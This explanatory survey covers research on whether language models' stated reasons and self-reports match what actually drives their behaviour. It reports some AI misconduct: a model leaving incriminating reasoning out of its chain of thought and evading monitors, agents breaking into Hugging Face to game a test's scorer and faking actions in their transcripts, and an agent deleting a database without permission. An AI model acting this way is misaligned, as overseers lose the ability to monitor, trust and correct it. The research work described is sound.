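Some explanations specify the change that should reverse the decision. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) used such explanations to test six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The candidates were possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile. One question was which of two films had the director who died later. A model picked one film, and its stated reason for rejecting another, *The Hole in the Wall*, was that the film's profile did not mention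 the director's death.

Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying that the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. The sentence was false, but the complaint was only that the profile lacked the information. The model kept its original choice when Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, about a season of Chilean football, and when he put either sentence in the profile of a film the model had not mentioned. The stated reason therefore seems to have affected the choice in this case.

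The evidence across many questions was mixed. When three models chose among four options, on some questions only one of the two sentences moved the choice to the rejected candidate. That sentence was the relevant one about 3.5 times as often as it was the other, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 8.3 times. Rastogi found no clear difference of this kind when the same models chose among six options, or when he tested three other models.

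In his strongest result, which came from the test with six options, an irrelevant sentence attracted the choice more in the profile of a candidate the model had rejected by name than in the profile of one it had not mentioned. An experimenter who added only relevant sentences, and only to the rejected candidates' profiles, might have attributed some of this effect to the stated reasons. In about 32% of the model's specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was already in the profile before the test.

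#### Larger models

A model can also propose the change that would reverse its own classification. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families to classify a text, then edit it as little as possible so that their classification would change. They gave the edited text back to the model and counted how often the label changed. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other.

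Larger models did much better, with the flip rate rising by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. The models ranged from about one billion to over 70 billion parameters, or roughly six doublings. That amounts to a rise of about 72 points, so the trend cannot continue far beyond that range. This limit helps reconcile the result with that of Mayne and colleagues, who found that explanations improved with size in the Qwen 3 family and tended to in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. They suggest that size matters up to a modest level of ability and little after that.

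A model can also score well on the flip rate without being able to identify what decided its first answer. Almost any competent reader can turn a favourable review into a hostile one by replacing "moving" with "tedious", and most classifiers will then change the label. Success may therefore show only that the model can recognise what makes a film review favourable or hostile. Failure is more informative, because it shows that the model's edit was not enough to change its own decision.

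In one variation of the study, Kalyvas and colleagues had the models first name the main evidence for their classification and then edit that evidence. This made the explanations more plausible to humans but less faithful to the models' behaviour. The edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked as important, but they flipped the label less often.

### Reports that follow the wording

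An agent may explain an action by citing its own condition, for example that it stopped because it was stuck. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such reports track the agent's situation. He had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new complaint. With each action, the models had to describe their state and rate how unpleasant it was from 1 to 7.

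In some runs the models could use a tool described as resetting their internal state and recommended for "elevated processing strain". The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. After models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A neutrally described tool for checking the system's status changed ratings less in all four models, and not at all in Claude Opus 4.5. None of the 200 runs succeeded at the task, so progress on the task does not explain the drop.

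Szeider then varied the tool's description and its reply separately. The soothing description with a neutral reply produced the full effect, a fall of 1.29 points. He also told the models that the language was cosmetic and that they should report only on how the task was going, but this did not suppress the effect in two of the four models.

These reports describe a state rather than give reasons for an action, so they do not show that the models would misstate why they did something. They may even be true. A patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain can be telling the truth about the pain, and Szeider allows that the tool's description might have changed some internal state, which the models then reported correctly. Whether or not the reports are true, someone who took the lower rating as a sign that the work was going better would be wrong. An agent that cited its reduced strain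 as a reason to carry on would be citing something that the tool's wording had produced.

### Whether such tests suit language models

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing faithfulness tests do not suit language models' explanations of themselves. Most of these tests alter an input and compare the outputs, a method that Herrewijnen and colleagues say relies on three assumptions that fail for language models.

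The first is that the same reasoning produces the same prediction. Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a changed answer may be chance, but experimenters can measure this variation. Rastogi set his models to choose the most probable fragment at every step and asked each question again without any edit, and none of the 1,264 choices changed. Mayne and colleagues ran two of their models repeatedly to estimate how well a predictor would do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, such a predictor would have reached an NSG of 78%, while the actual figure was 36%, so randomness explains about a third of that model's shortfall from 100%.

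The second assumption is that models treat similar inputs similarly. In practice, a missing comma or an extra space can change an answer, so an edit may have an effect unrelated to its meaning. Experimenters can check for this with a control edit, like the sentence about Chilean football. Rastogi found that this irrelevant sentence did have an effect, which depended on where he put it. The worry is therefore justified, but a well-designed experiment can detect the problem.

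The third assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may ignore the text and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still assign a sentiment to a review after researchers remove every word that expresses one. But if the model had cited those words as its reason, this result is evidence that the explanation was false, as Herrewijnen and colleagues grant. The assumption of independence is a problem for tests that change one factor at a time, because they can miss combinations like the low income and missed payment in the loan example. Mayne and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting two features change together. They also take their altered cases from real records, which answers the further complaint that artificial edits produce unnatural texts to which models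 respond oddly.

The objection therefore applies more to careless tests than to testing in general. Herrewijnen and colleagues do not discuss measures of prediction like NSG separately, because they regard them as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. They want researchers to judge explanations partly by whether they help people decide what to do, but they say nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal also needs tests of faithfulness. A more serious limitation is that nearly all this evidence comes from choices among a few fixed answers. Mayne and colleagues say that extending their measure to free text is still an open problem, and an agent's decision to delete a folder, made after many steps, is even less like a yes-or-no diagnosis than free text is.

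### Training for faithful explanations

If models misstate their reasons partly because nobody has trained them to do otherwise, training might help. Cheah and colleagues tried this on two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted text into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says the motive was to be helpful. Inserting the word "secretly" might change the model's answer to wanting the credit. If it does, the explanation should mention the word, and otherwise it should not. The model earned a reward whenever its explanation met this standard, which penalised both leaving out an insertion that had changed the answer and citing one that had not.

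They scored the results by the correlation between an inserted word's influence and the model's mention of it. A model scores zero if it always mentions the word or never does. When half the insertions are influential, and the model omits influential words as often as it mentions harmless ones, a correlation of 0.5 means that influence and mention match in 75% of cases.

Before training, the scores were close to zero. After training, they rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on randomly inserted words. For hints about what a user or teacher believes, the paper reports scores of 0.664 and 0.607. Those two figures need checking because the paper reports the same pair for a different experiment, in which the researchers trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. Models trained only in this way could often detect an influence,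 but when they had to explain their answers, they tended to write generic explanations that did not mention it.

The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but hardly to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on hints, and Qwen showed no such transfer. This weak transfer matters more than the headline scores because a developer can't list in advance everything that might sway a model. The researchers recorded only once, before training, which insertions were influential, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from the models' decisions shifting to match those records. They detected mentions by matching forms of the inserted word, so an explanation that brought up "secretly" only to dismiss it would presumably have counted as disclosure.

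Despite these doubts, the results suggest that some unfaithfulness is a flaw in current models that training can reduce, not a limit of their design. They do not show that a model trained this way would disclose a kind of influence that was absent from its training.

### Reading the reasons of deployed agents

Developers also rely on the chain of thought to catch misconduct, and this has recently become harder. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its reasoning.

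This finding is narrower than a general loss of faithfulness. It rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and the company reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But Astra more often leaves out the information someone would need to understand why an agent did something forbidden. Fortune (2026) reported a related worry about Astra's use of looped Transformers, networks that can pass their internal values through the same layers several times before writing anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

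After something has gone wrong, investigators often have only logs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the chains of thought, and the messages the agents sent one another. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and less interested in stealing the answers.

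The investigators could compare what the agents wrote with what they did. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, which makes a search for solutions an unlikely motive. One agent coordinating others hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it had to attack. When the other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. This resembles Anscombe's check on intentions, since the agent stopped pursuing the means once it no longer expected them to serve the end.

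But the investigators had little time and a huge amount of text, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. Those agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the original agents had faked, though the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious. The investigators also could not query the model behind most of the original agents, so they could not rerun a decision with one consideration changed.

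## Whether a model can know its own reasons

Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models and found that much of what a model says about its decisions could have come from a competent observer. If the transcript doesn't show whether the disk agent picked the folder for its age or its size, an observer can only guess, and so can the agent unless it has introspective access, meaning a way to learn about its own internal states that the observer lacks.

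### How Claude adds two numbers

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model that gave a wrong account of how it added two numbers. The company's researchers examined activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel computations, one estimating the sum's approximate size and the other working out the last digit exactly. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

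Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the sums without any such guide. Its explanation justifies the answer, since anyone can carry the 1 and confirm that the total is 95, but it wrongly describes how Claude reached that total. An observer who knew only how people add would have made the same mistake.

The tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, and Anthropic warns that its tools may distort some of the results. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the method showed that its chain of thought was accurate, because it matched internal activity that represented the square root of 64. But when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no evidence of.

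A model can also describe itself correctly without examining itself. By default, Claude replies that it lacks the information to answer a question, but internal activity that marks a name as known suppresses this reply. Claude did not recognise the name Michael Batkin, so it declined to answer a question about him. When researchers artificially switched on the "known" activity, Claude said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. "I don't know who that is" will usually be true, but Claude says it because the name seems unfamiliar, without searching through what it knows.

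### What would count as access

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective.

- It is accurate. Models sometimes claim knowledge they lack, or deny knowledge they have.
- It is grounded, which means that it depends causally on the state and would change if the state did. A model that calls itself a "transformer-based language model" is right, but it says this because of its training, not because it has inspected its own design.
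- The dependence is internal. A model that has written several strange replies may conclude that someone has manipulated it, but anyone who read the same replies could conclude this too.
- The model registers the state before describing it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a network so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may start with "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and add "love" only because that word has become the likeliest.

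The condition of internality affects how to read Szeider's result with the fake reset tool. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of its own strain were still more than 1.3 points lower five actions after it used the tool. Its earlier ratings were presumably part of the text it was continuing, so the later ones could have stayed low just because the model was matching them.

Access may still not be enough. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent something about its own states, not just use them. A model that labels a review hostile is using its internal states, but we wouldn't say it is examining them. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a network passed some threshold. Its reports might be reliable, and they would depend directly on the network's state, but the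 rule would not be introspecting.

The colleague who lost her folder would be happy with reports as reliable as a smoke alarm, but reasons are harder to report than smoke. The explanation "I deleted it because it was large" describes both the folder's size and the role that size played in the deletion. An agent could report the size correctly and still be wrong about its role.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

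In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model knows more about itself than an observer does. Their experiment had four steps.

1. They recorded how one model, which we can call A, responded to many prompts.
2. They trained A to answer hypothetical questions about its own behaviour, such as whether its response to a given prompt would favour the short or the long term.
3. They trained another model, B, to answer the same questions about A, using the same records.
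4. They asked both models about new prompts and compared the predictions with what A actually did.

Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even though the second model had seen the same evidence of that behaviour. They concluded that the first model was using information its behaviour did not reveal. They obtained this result on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

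Song and colleagues objected in 2025 that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. Lindsey reports that Song's team found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain. In the same way, a twin may predict someone's choices better than a stranger can, without direct access to that person's thoughts.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another test by Song and colleagues, which compared models' answers about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

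Model A might also have predicted its own behavior by simulation, as Singh and colleagues note and Binder's group acknowledges. A could process the imagined prompt much as it would process a real one, then report the result. This would give A an advantage over B even if A did not represent anything about its own states.

Simulation could still help a model find its reasons. An agent that could simulate its choices accurately could ask whether it would have deleted the folder if the folder had been small, and then if the folder had been new. It would be running the same experiment on itself that an outsider runs by changing the case. So far, models seem poor at a similar task. Laine and colleagues described situations in which two decision rules applied equally well, and had models predict which one they would follow. According to Lindsey, every model in that study did only slightly better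 than chance.

Models do better at describing their general tendencies. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices without describing the pattern to them. When asked how they tend to choose between two lotteries, the models answered that they were risk-seeking. The question did not hint at this answer, so the training must have changed something that affected both the choices and the description.

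The mechanism behind these self-descriptions may be very simple. Wang and colleagues got similar self-descriptions when they confined the training to a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity. A pattern that pushes a model towards risky choices might also push it towards the word "risk-seeking", without the model examining its conduct. The description would still be true, and it would depend on the same thing that causes the risky choices. But an agent's general disposition doesn't explain why it did something on a particular occasion. Even a reckless agent might have checked this folder carefully before deleting it.

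### Noticing an inserted concept

As a network processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, altered Claude's activations directly. To find the pattern for a word such as "ocean", he recorded the activations just before Claude replied to "Tell me about ocean" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told Claude that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, added the pattern, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

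A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has just written "ocean" for no apparent reason can infer from its own words that something is wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The model often missed weak injections. In one trial with "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections could dominate the reply. With "vegetables", the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

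Lindsey checked whether the injections simply made Claude more likely to say yes. They did not do so on unrelated questions that it normally answered with no. He also invited Claude to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected one without claiming a detection. Claude still succeeded on 9 of 50 trials. But when he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

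Claude also described how the injected thoughts felt, saying, for instance, that one stood out unnaturally. Lindsey could verify that Claude had detected an injection and named the concept, but he couldn't verify these descriptions and thinks Claude may have invented them.

Another of his experiments concerned whether Claude had meant to do something.

1. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind.
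2. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply.
3. He asked whether Claude had meant to say that. It typically answered that the word was an accident.
4. He repeated the test, but injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations while it processed the sentence. Claude disowned the word less often.

The text was the same with and without the injection, so in judging it Claude was also using earlier activations related to what it had been about to say. Injecting the concept only after the reply did not have a similar effect.

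When Claude accepted the word as its own, it also made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. The real cause was Lindsey's injection, which Claude had not identified. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that models can tell whether an output fits what they were about to do, but Claude gave false reasons for the word in the same replies.

### Replications and objections

At least five groups took up Lindsey's question within months, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). Outsiders cannot alter Claude's activations, so several groups used open models, which anyone can download and alter. They found that models detect that a concept has been injected far more reliably than they identify it, and that an injection can make a model more likely to answer yes. Lindsey had tested Claude for this bias and not found it.

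Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that the results in open models depended heavily on how the question was worded. Some evidence of introspection remained after they controlled for several kinds of bias towards answering yes. They argue that a model can detect that something is unusual without access to what it is.

Singh and colleagues asked whether such models detect injections in particular or just anything strange. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but began the prompt by telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both passed a version of Lindsey's original test. When the only answers allowed were "injection" and "nothing", both often reported an injection on these new trials too. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama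 performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "nothing".

This shows that a model can pass the original test without being aware of injections specifically, but not that the models have no access to their states. *Latent Introspection* (2026) points out that a manipulated prompt also changes internal states, so a model that mixes up the two may simply not know where the change came from. Singh and colleagues agree that monitoring a state is different from knowing its source.

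The experiment in *Latent Introspection* also made it harder for a model to succeed by reading the text. The researchers injected a concept while Qwen-32B processed the first turn of a conversation, then stopped the injection before the second turn. The transcript was the same with or without the injection. Under some prompts, the model's replies and its later activations still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. The paper proposes a modest explanation, that the injected pattern persists and later processing reads it.

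Singh and colleagues also object to a different kind of experiment. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model. They showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, which seemed to show that it could monitor its own activations.

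But in one version of the test, the groups largely matched the sentences' meaning. One sentence was about telling a crying baby "I loved her" and another about telling her "I hated her", so the model could have sorted them by whether they described something wrong. When Singh and colleagues used groups that still depended on the activations but had nothing to do with meaning, accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. In another version, a simple classifier that saw only the words, before the network processed them, did at least as well as the model.

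They found a similar problem in work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who had models predict how strongly they would hold on to a fact when the prompt contradicted it, for instance by suggesting that the capital of France was Rome. On one measure, Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. An experimenter therefore has to check how well the answer can be predicted from the question alone before crediting a model with introspective access.

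### What a model can put into words

Injected concepts are unlike anything a model encounters in normal use. Whether a model can give its reasons depends more on which of its ordinary internal states it can report. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied this, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

For each word, they looked for a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say it, either immediately or later on. They calculated, for each layer ℓ:

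J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ at or after t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activations at layer ℓ while the network processes the fragment of text at position t. The derivative measures how much a small change in those activations would alter the final layer at that position or a later one. Averaging over a thousand varied texts keeps general effects and removes those specific to one context. Multiplying activations by J(ℓ) and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of what the model is disposed to say. Gurnee and colleagues call the activity made up of a few such word patterns the J-space.

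Researchers told Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered "Soccer", that word was near the top of the list. When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, Claude answered "Rugby".

They then took whole patterns for concepts, obtained in the same way as Lindsey's, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for 6–7% of the pattern's variation. Swapping that part alone put the new answer among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the part outside. Therefore, most of what the network represents about a concept seems to contribute little to what it reports.

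Claude also reasons with J-space activity. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it must first work out that the animal is a spider. The pattern for "spider" appeared, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Similar swaps redirected the answer to 70% of two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Claude could probably report an intermediate conclusion like this correctly, because its reports and reasoning draw on the same activity.

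Other behaviour does not depend on the J-space. In one test, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | What Claude did after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Answered "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Answered Victor Hugo, not García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Continued in Spanish |
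| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Still noticed an inserted French sentence |

The change made Claude call the passage French, but Claude still wrote in Spanish. Claude must have had information about the language in more than one form, and used one form to report the language and another to write. A model could likewise give a false reason for an action without trying to mislead, if the state it used to explain the action was not the one that produced it.

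A test with line breaks shows how a model can report something it normally uses without words. Claude can continue a passage and keep its lines to a consistent width, which requires some record of their length. As it did so, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the patterns that represent numbers did not change where it broke the line. Asking Claude how long a line was brought numbers into the J-space, and it answered 46. But a line's length is a fact about the text, and a model that can report the length may not be able to report that the length caused the line break.

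This may help explain the addition example. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the J-space in that order. The model could presumably have reported these values, but the procedure that turned 4 and 17 into 21 may run outside the J-space, as line-breaking does. This is only a guess, because swaps worked poorly for small numbers. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or their method misses them.

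The researchers also suppressed the most active J-space patterns across many layers. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell nearly to zero. A model that can classify a film review without the J-space may be unable to report what decided the classification. Researchers have often used such quick classifications to test whether models' explanations are faithful, but reasoning that takes several steps may be easier to report.

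These findings are about Anthropic's own models, and the method is approximate. It looks only for concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, but a reason like "nobody had opened the folder for two years" takes many tokens to express.

Even so, the claim that models have no access to their internal states is hard to defend. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that models cannot introspect on their decisions because the process that produces an explanation is the same one that produces a prediction, and has no information about how the prediction came about. The line-break test fits this view. But Claude's report of the sport it had thought of depended on an internal state that no reader of the text could see, and networks of this kind can use internal values they computed earlier. Their access appears to be good for some states and poor for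 others, which would be unexpected if their design ruled it out.

### Training models to report on themselves

If models have some access to their states, training might teach them to use it. In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights for each feature. A model might learn, for example, to weight rent three times as heavily as the view when choosing between flats. The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each feature.

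The models reported their weights accurately. They could not have guessed the weights from what people usually care about, because the weights were random, or inferred them from their own choices, because they did not see those choices when they answered. Training the models to report the weights made their reports more accurate, and Plunkett and colleagues found that the improvement carried over to decisions they had not trained the models to make.

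A weight describes how much a consideration counts in a choice, so knowing a weight is closer to knowing a reason than noticing an injected word is. But as Singh and colleagues report, Plunkett's group acknowledged that the models might be recalling stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a decision as they make it. Someone who knows she is careful with money can say she chose a flat for its low rent without thinking back to the decision. Explanations like this will usually be right, but hers will be wrong if she chose the flat for the view.

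Training also improves the detection of injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa gave models a small amount of extra training on the task. When then tested on concepts that were not in the training, models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named the concept in 71.2% of cases, with no false alarms. Lindsey's best result without training was about 20%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites this to support its view that models have more introspective ability than they normally display. Singh and colleagues suggest that such training may add a special mechanism for the task rather than reveal a general capacity.

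The skill carried over to new concepts, but these were new examples of the same kind of event. Rivera and Africa also found that, as the network processes different injected patterns, it gradually turns them towards one shared direction associated with detection. This is consistent with a general mechanism for detecting injections, but it gives little reason to expect that the same model would be better at explaining why it deleted a folder.

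In 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe their own computations. They used other methods to establish facts about a model's workings, such as which parts of an input affected its output, and treated these facts as the correct answers. The trained models could describe some cases they had not been trained on. A model generally explained its own computations better than a different model could explain them, even when the other model was more capable. As with Binder's experiment, some of this advantage could come from similarity between the explaining model and the model being explained.

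#### Confessions

In 2025, OpenAI tried training a model to report its own misconduct. After its main answer, the model wrote a confession, a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, and a model that admitted to cheating kept whatever reward its main answer had earned.

A model can confess truthfully without introspective access. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could have learned from its log that it had run a destructive command without permission, as could any careful reader. Such a confession would still be useful to someone without time to read the log. But the log might not show why the agent chose that command, so a model could become very good at confessing breaches without getting any better at knowing its reasons.

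The reward also depends on how the trainer finds out what is true. Plunkett's group set the weights, and researchers who inject concepts know which ones they used, so they can score a model's reports exactly. For most ordinary decisions, nobody has a known answer to check against. If a judge scores a confession by reading the transcript, the model earns no reward for admitting a motive that left no trace there, and it may be rewarded for admitting something that merely looks likely. It could learn to confess to whatever the judge tends to look for, which would make its explanations more plausible but not more faithful.

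Training a model's reports can also change the behaviour they describe. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. Similarly, a model trained to say that it weighs rent heavily might start to weigh rent heavily. Its reports would then become more accurate even though it had learned nothing about how it used to choose. To detect this, an experimenter would have to measure the weights again after training and compare them with the old ones.

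## Weighing reasons and questioning goals

Plunkett's models accurately reported how heavily they weighted rent when choosing a flat, but the researchers had picked the weights at random, so nothing justified them. The disk agent could also be right that it deleted the folder because nobody had opened it for two years. The colleague could believe this and still object that disuse is a poor reason to delete archived survey data, that the data mattered more than forty gigabytes of space, or that nobody needed the space because a new disk was arriving the next day. To answer her, the agent would have to see which considerations apply, rank those that conflict, and ask whether its goal is worth pursuing.

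### Reasons as default rules

Ordinary logic handles conflicts between obligations badly. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, show this with two principles that look harmless. The first is that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails. The second is that if you ought to do each of two compatible things, you ought to do both. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink, and also ought not to. Meeting Sam entails either meeting him or throwing him into a canal, so you ought to do one or the other. Doing one or the other is compatible with not meeting him, so you ought to do both, and the only way to do that is to throw Sam into the canal.

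The philosopher John Horty handles conflicts between reasons with default rules, which he took from computer science and developed into a theory of reasons in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). A default rule X → Y means that X favours Y, and Horty calls X the reason. If Tweety is a bird, that is a reason to conclude that Tweety flies, but the conclusion no longer holds if Tweety turns out to be a penguin. Some rules can also take priority over others.

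Suppose you have promised to meet your friend Emma for lunch, and on the way you see a child drowning in a canal. (In Nair and Horty's version, the person in the canal is another friend, Max.) There are two rules:

- δ₁: you promised → meet Emma
- δ₂: a child is drowning → rescue the child

The second has priority, written δ₁ < δ₂. The background facts are that you promised, that a child is drowning, and that you cannot do both. Horty considers each set of rules you might adopt and works out which rules would then be binding. A binding rule has to meet three conditions:

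1. It is triggered, meaning that its reason follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the rules you have adopted.
2. It is not conflicted, meaning that those facts and conclusions do not exclude its own conclusion.
3. It is not defeated, meaning that no triggered rule of higher priority has a conclusion that excludes its own.

You should act on a set that contains exactly the rules it makes binding.

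| Rules you adopt | Rules then binding | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| None | δ₂ | No |
| δ₁ | None | No |
| δ₂ | δ₂ | Yes |
| δ₁ and δ₂ | None | No |

If you adopt only the promise rule, the higher-priority rescue rule defeats it. But the rescue rule isn't binding either, because meeting Emma would rule out the rescue. Only the set containing just δ₂ matches, so you ought to rescue the child. Without the priority, δ₁ alone would also match, and the theory would not determine whether you ought to meet Emma or rescue the child. If the child were within arm's reach and you could still get to lunch, both rules would be binding, and you ought to do both.

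This is more complicated than putting two reasons on a scale, but Nair and Horty argue that weighing cannot explain everything reasons do. Before you weigh two things you could do, you have to settle whether you can do both, and that may itself take reasoning about buses and trains. A reason can also lose its force without being outweighed. If you believe a child is drowning in a canal only because a passer-by shouted it, learning that he shouts this every day removes your reason for the belief without giving you any new evidence that the canal is empty. Philosophers call this undercutting. The bribe that got April into Yale might work the same way.

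Horty's theory takes the reasons as given. It does not establish that a drowning child matters more than lunch, so somebody has to supply that priority. *Reasons as Defaults* allows further default rules to settle priorities, but those rules also need a source. Unlike the if-then rules in Groff and Symons's argument about practical wisdom, default rules allow for exceptions, but recognising an exception nobody has listed still takes judgement.

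### An agent that learns from a judge's reasons

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding Horty's rules to a reinforcement learning agent, which tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns which actions bring the highest total. The agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge in a simple grid world. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a part of the bridge where somebody is standing, it pushes that person in.

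At each step, the agent would work as follows.

1. It receives a list of morally relevant facts, such as that somebody is drowning or that somebody is on the bridge.
2. It works out which of its rules are binding. If more than one set of rules qualifies, it picks one at random.
3. A filter removes every move that does not fit those rules, and the agent chooses from the moves that remain.
4. If it does something wrong, a human judge tells it what it should have done and why.
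5. It adds the judge's reason as a new rule, unless it already has that rule, and gives the rule priority over those it had just followed.

Suppose the agent has one rule to wait when somebody is on the bridge and another to rescue anyone who is drowning, but neither rule has priority. It happens to wait, and the person in the water drowns. The judge tells the agent that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. From then on, the agent gives the rescue rule priority.

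People correct one another this way all the time, and the agent would not need to compose an explanation afterwards. A programmer could look up the rule that had excluded a move, as with MYCIN. But the updating procedure is crude. If the agent was following two rules and only one conflicted with the judge's, the judge's rule would still gain priority over both. Judges may also contradict each other, a problem Baum and colleagues leave for later work.

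Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first version, with a program in place of the human judge. The program taught the agent that rescuing people takes priority over not pushing anyone into the water. Somebody fell into the water in 631 of 1,000 test runs, and the agent rescued them every time. In 44 runs, a person on the bridge was in its way, and the agent pushed that person in.

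She compared it with an agent that had no rules and learned only from rewards for delivering and rescuing and a penalty for pushing. Somebody fell in during 874 of that agent's runs, and it made every rescue and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where the person would fall and went there in advance, whereas the agent with rules often delivered its package before anyone needed help.

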